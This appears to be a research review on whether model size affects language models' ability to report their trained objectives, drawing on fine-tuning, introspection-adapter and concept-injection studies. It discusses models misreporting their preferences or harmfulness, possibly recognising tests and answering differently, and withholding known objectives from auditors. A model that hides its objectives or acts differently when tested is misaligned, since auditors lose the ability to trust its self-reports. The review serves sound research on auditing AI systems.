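Decision performance reached about 0.9 at every size, but faithfulness did not. Before fine-tuning, all the models except the smallest were more faithful than chance, and larger models were more faithful than smaller ones. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that common sense guided both their choices and their reports. Fine-tuning then replaced the common-sense preferences with random ones, and the reports no longer matched the choices. Only the 32-billion-parameter model began to recover its earlier, moderate faithfulness.

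The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended with negative faithfulness, so they tended to report the weights backwards. For example, a model might choose quiet washing machines but report preferring noisy ones. The researchers have no firm explanation. Blandfort and Pawar found something similar in some of their models, which rated themselves as most resistant to pressure from users where they gave in most.

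The result also depends on when training stops, so it is weaker evidence for an effect of size than it first appears. With better settings, the 32-billion-parameter model's faithfulness rose from about 0.25 at step 1,000 to 0.83 at step 3,000, while its decision performance rose only from 0.82 to 0.92. Stopping at step 1,000 would have produced a model that had learned its preferences well but could barely report them.

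The researchers chose those settings by trying 15 combinations and picking the one with the best average of decision performance and faithfulness. The 0.83 therefore shows what the model can do under favourable conditions. They ran this search only for the largest Qwen model, and the smaller ones might have improved with a similar search.

The tests of Google's Gemma 4 covered 15 combinations across two sizes, a 31-billion-parameter model and the smaller E4B. Only runs with the larger model combined decision performance of at least 0.9 with faithfulness of at least 0.8, and even its faithfulness was low in some settings.

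### Where a preference is stored

A further experiment suggests that a model's size may matter less than where training stores the preference. Qwen3-14B could not report its weights faithfully when the adapter covered all 40 layers. Its reports became much more faithful when Atkinson and colleagues trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. Training only later layers didn't help, so the improvement didn't come simply from training fewer parameters.

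They hypothesize that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference in a layer early enough for the mechanisms it already uses to answer verbally. To test this, they estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choices and to reports in versions of the 32-billion-parameter model. In the faithful versions, both depended most on layer 38. In the unfaithful versions, reports still depended most on layer 38, but choices depended most on layer 49, which is too late for the model to use in its reports.

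The introspection adapter, which trains models to describe their own behaviour, shows a similar pattern. When Shenoy and colleagues restricted it to a single layer of Qwen3-14B, its performance improved from the early to the middle layers and dropped after that.

Larger models might report better partly because they are deeper. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, which leaves more layers between storing a preference and putting it into words. This is conjecture, and Atkinson and colleagues don't explain why the preferences move to earlier layers during training. If the conjecture is right, a developer could improve a small model's reports by training different layers.

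A model that reports its objectives poorly when it answers at once can also do better if it reasons first. The researchers had trained the 32-billion model to answer at once, but when they let it reason during the test, its faithfulness stayed fairly high throughout training. This evidence comes from a single training run. The model may have imagined some choices and worked out its weights from them. That would still be objective awareness, because the prompt contains no past choices, but it wouldn't require the model to read its weights directly.

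In Plunkett and colleagues' original experiment, by contrast, GPT-4o reported its weights only slightly better than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The ability may therefore appear above a threshold that depends on training, rather than improve steadily with size.

### Larger models with an introspection adapter

Shenoy and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen3 on the same five categories of planted behaviour. With the adapter, the share of correct reports on new behaviours from those categories rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without it, the share stayed below 10% at every size.

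One explanation is that larger models hold more information about their behaviour in a form they can put into words. Another is that a larger model with an adapter is better at translating changes in its weights into descriptions, as it is at other tasks. The larger models may also have learned the planted behaviours more thoroughly. If the adapters had the same rank at every size, those on larger models had more trainable weights, because larger models have more layers and wider ones.

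The comparison counts only correct reports, so it can't show whether reports became more trustworthy. Suppose a small model reports a behaviour in 40% of answers when it has that behaviour and in 5% when it doesn't. A larger model with rates of 80% and 20% would report the behaviour more often, but each report would be weaker evidence, because the ratio of true to false report rates falls from 8 to 4.

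### Self-ratings in three sizes of GPT-4.1

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, the full-size GPT-4.1 models rated themselves as more harmful than the mini and nano versions did after the same kind of harmful training. For the models trained on wrong trivia answers, the gap may partly reflect real differences in behaviour, because the full-size model was also the most harmful, at 0.80 compared with 0.60 for mini and 0.73 for nano.

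Size is easier to separate from behaviour in the models trained on insecure code. The full-size model's measured harmfulness in this table is calculated from the average over the three sizes.

| Model | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness | Self-rating after corrective training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | about 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.31 |

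The mini version was the most harmful of the three but rated itself the least harmful. Corrective training made it less harmful, but its self-rated harmfulness went up. Nano's self-rating also went up, and its measured harmfulness rose slightly. Only the full-size model's self-rating fell after the correction.

The results for the trivia models suggest that the full-size model could have rated itself more accurately without being more self-aware. After corrective training, its measured harmfulness was 0.18 and it rated itself 0.00. The two smaller models still averaged about 0.56 but rated themselves 0.26 and 0.17. All three now described themselves as fairly harmless, which was close to the truth only for the full-size model, because the training had largely corrected its behavior. The training may have restored the usual self-description of a helpful assistant at every size, regardless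 of how the model behaved.

The training also differed by size. Vaugrante and colleagues set the learning-rate multiplier, which scales how far each training step moves the weights, to 2 for the two larger models and 0.1 for nano. They trained only one model of each size on each dataset, so the effect of size is hard to separate from the effects of such differences.

### Predicting behaviour and noticing injected concepts

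Blandfort and Pawar compared models by capability more than by size. Their frontier models were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and their six smaller models included Llama 3.3 70B, so the two groups also differ in developer and training. On the four evaluations suitable for this comparison, the correlation between models' predictions of their own behaviour and their actual behaviour was only 0.02 higher for the frontier models (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.17). The average correlation over all nine evaluations was just 0.04, so even a gain of 0.10 would be a large relative improvement, and the interval includes gains of that size.

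They also plotted the accuracy of self-reports against each model's score on exam questions. The correlation was 0.48 (p ≈ 0.12). If the 12 entries were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about −0.13 to 0.83, but they are not, because three models appear twice. An experiment would need about 32 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.48.

The improvements that did appear were not specific to models predicting their own behaviour. When the frontier models saw the exact test items, their predictions matched smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. They seem to have become better at predicting AI assistants in general.

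The most cautious models also show less behaviour to predict. The researchers had to drop nine combinations of model and evaluation, most of them involving frontier models, because the model never showed the behaviour being tested. This could be good behaviour, or the models could have recognised the tests, a possibility the researchers couldn't check.

The trend with capability looks clearer for injected concepts. Blandfort and Pawar cite the original study, Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, as finding that more capable models detect them better. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* tested this on smaller models by injecting a concept while the model read one of several sentences, then asking the model which sentence that was. The results for Llama depend heavily on the scoring.

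| Parameters | Best layer and strength (chance 20%) | Average over layers and strengths (chance 10%) | The same average after training on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | at most 20% | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| 3 billion | about 65% | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| 8 billion | about 88% | 16.8% | 28.3% |

The larger models do far better than the smaller ones with the best choice of layer and injection strength, but they are only slightly above chance when averaged over all the choices. After training on the task, the smaller models do better than the larger ones, and a 1-billion-parameter model that had failed the task completely could learn it. One possible reason for the reversal is that an injection of a given strength disturbs a small model more, which gives training a clearer signal.

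Other studies provide less evidence. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) found no evidence that eight open models, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, could report changes that experimenters made to their internal activity. But it tested most of the models with changes at only one location and one strength, and it warns that they might succeed with other settings. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Qwen3-235B detected more injected changes than Gemma 3 27B, and a rigid answer format suppressed detection only in Gemma. These models come from different families, so the differences may not be due to size.

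The flat result for prediction and the upward trend for detection can both be right. A model that gets better at noticing an injected concept doesn't necessarily learn how often it gives in to users on law questions, because that rate depends on many conversations and an injection happens in one. Neither ability guarantees that a model can rate its own harmfulness, or that an adapter can get it to describe a planted habit. Reporting a trained objective is a fifth task, and the best evidence on how model size affects it is the experiment with random weights.

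### What could change as models grow

Several changes could make larger models' reports better or worse.

| Possible change with size | Likely effect on reports | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Richer concepts | More objectives match something the model can name | Conjecture |
| Better inference about training | More correct reports, but also more correct guesses | Some evidence, mostly for guesses |
| Objectives with more conditions and parts | Less complete reports | Conjecture |
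| Stronger trained self-description | More stock answers | Evidence that it suppresses reports, but not that it grows with size |
| Better recognition of tests | Answers that may differ between tests and ordinary use | Some evidence for recognition |
| More ability to withhold | More denials of known objectives | Conjecture |

Richer concepts would matter most if fine-tuning works by pushing a model toward a concept it already has. A small model trained to favour investments that hold their value during a recession might have no closer concept than "safe", while a larger one might have the concept of a defensive investment. The larger model would then report its objective more precisely, even with no better access to its own internal states.

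Better inference would make answers based on general knowledge of AI training more accurate, but no better at revealing an unusual objective, the kind an auditor most needs to find. Blandfort and Pawar's frontier models may already be starting to show this pattern.

Developers also give their most capable models more to do, so the models' objectives may become harder to describe. Following a user's request unless it conflicts with a company's policy, and the policy unless it conflicts with the law, is a harder objective to report than a preference for gambling. Small models have often failed to report triggers, but researchers would have to train the same conditional objective into larger models to find out whether they can report it.

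Training models to describe themselves in a certain way can clearly hide what they are able to report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that removing Gemma's refusal direction raised its detection of injected concepts. Training models to prefer answers that affirm having thoughts and internal states over answers that deny it also raised detection substantially. The flat rate of unaided reports across Shenoy and colleagues' three Qwen models is equally consistent with a growing gap between what models can report and what they do report, and with an adapter that works better in larger models.

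*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in the Qwen family, behavioural differences linked to awareness of being evaluated appeared only in models with at least 30 billion parameters. The trend was not smooth on every measure. Answer length, for example, differed at 30 billion but not at 235 billion. To answer a test strategically, a model would need both to recognise it and to have a reason to hide its objective. None of these comparisons by size measures whether larger models withhold more.

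### A study that would settle more

Atkinson and colleagues have already planted objectives that a model can't guess, tested a range of sizes within one family, and checked that each size learned the behaviour. But all their objectives are weights on five attributes, so the results provide little evidence about other kinds. The researchers also trained the models only on examples of choices, and didn't ask them how someone else would weigh the same attributes.

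A broader study would draw objectives at random from a list fixed in advance, including simple, conditional and compound ones. It would train models of every size in at least two families on each objective, once with examples and once with rewards. Because reports can lag behind behaviour, the researchers would question each model when it first reached a set level of accuracy and again after further training. They would also vary which layers they trained, or they might mistake an effect of where the objective is stored for an effect of model size.

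At each size, an untrained copy would answer the same questions, and every model would also answer them about AI systems in general. If T is the share of answers from the trained model that name the objective, and U is the share from the untrained one, the gain specific to the model is

G = (T_self − U_self) − (T_general − U_general).

Suppose a small trained model names its objective in 40% of answers about itself and 15% of answers about AI systems in general, while its untrained copy does so in 10% of both. Then G is (40 − 10) − (15 − 10) = 25 percentage points. Suppose a larger trained model does so in 70% and 45% of answers, and its untrained copy in 35% of both. G is then (70 − 35) − (45 − 35), which is also 25. The larger model names its objective far more often only because it guesses better.

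The number of objectives matters more than the number of answers. If models of one size could report 40% of their objectives and models of another size 60%, a study would need about 97 objectives at each size to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using the same objectives at both sizes would probably reduce that number. With five sizes and two training methods, 97 objectives would require 970 fine-tuned models, before any repeats. That would be expensive but feasible, since Shenoy and colleagues list 682 fine-tuned models in the training set for their adapter.

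The researchers could then add an introspection adapter or honesty training to some of the models. If unaided reports stayed flat with size while G rose sharply with this help, larger models would probably be more aware of their objectives than their unaided reports show. If G also stayed flat with help, there would be little reason to expect greater size alone to solve the problem. Only a developer could extend the series to frontier models, because outsiders can't freely fine-tune those models or save copies during training.
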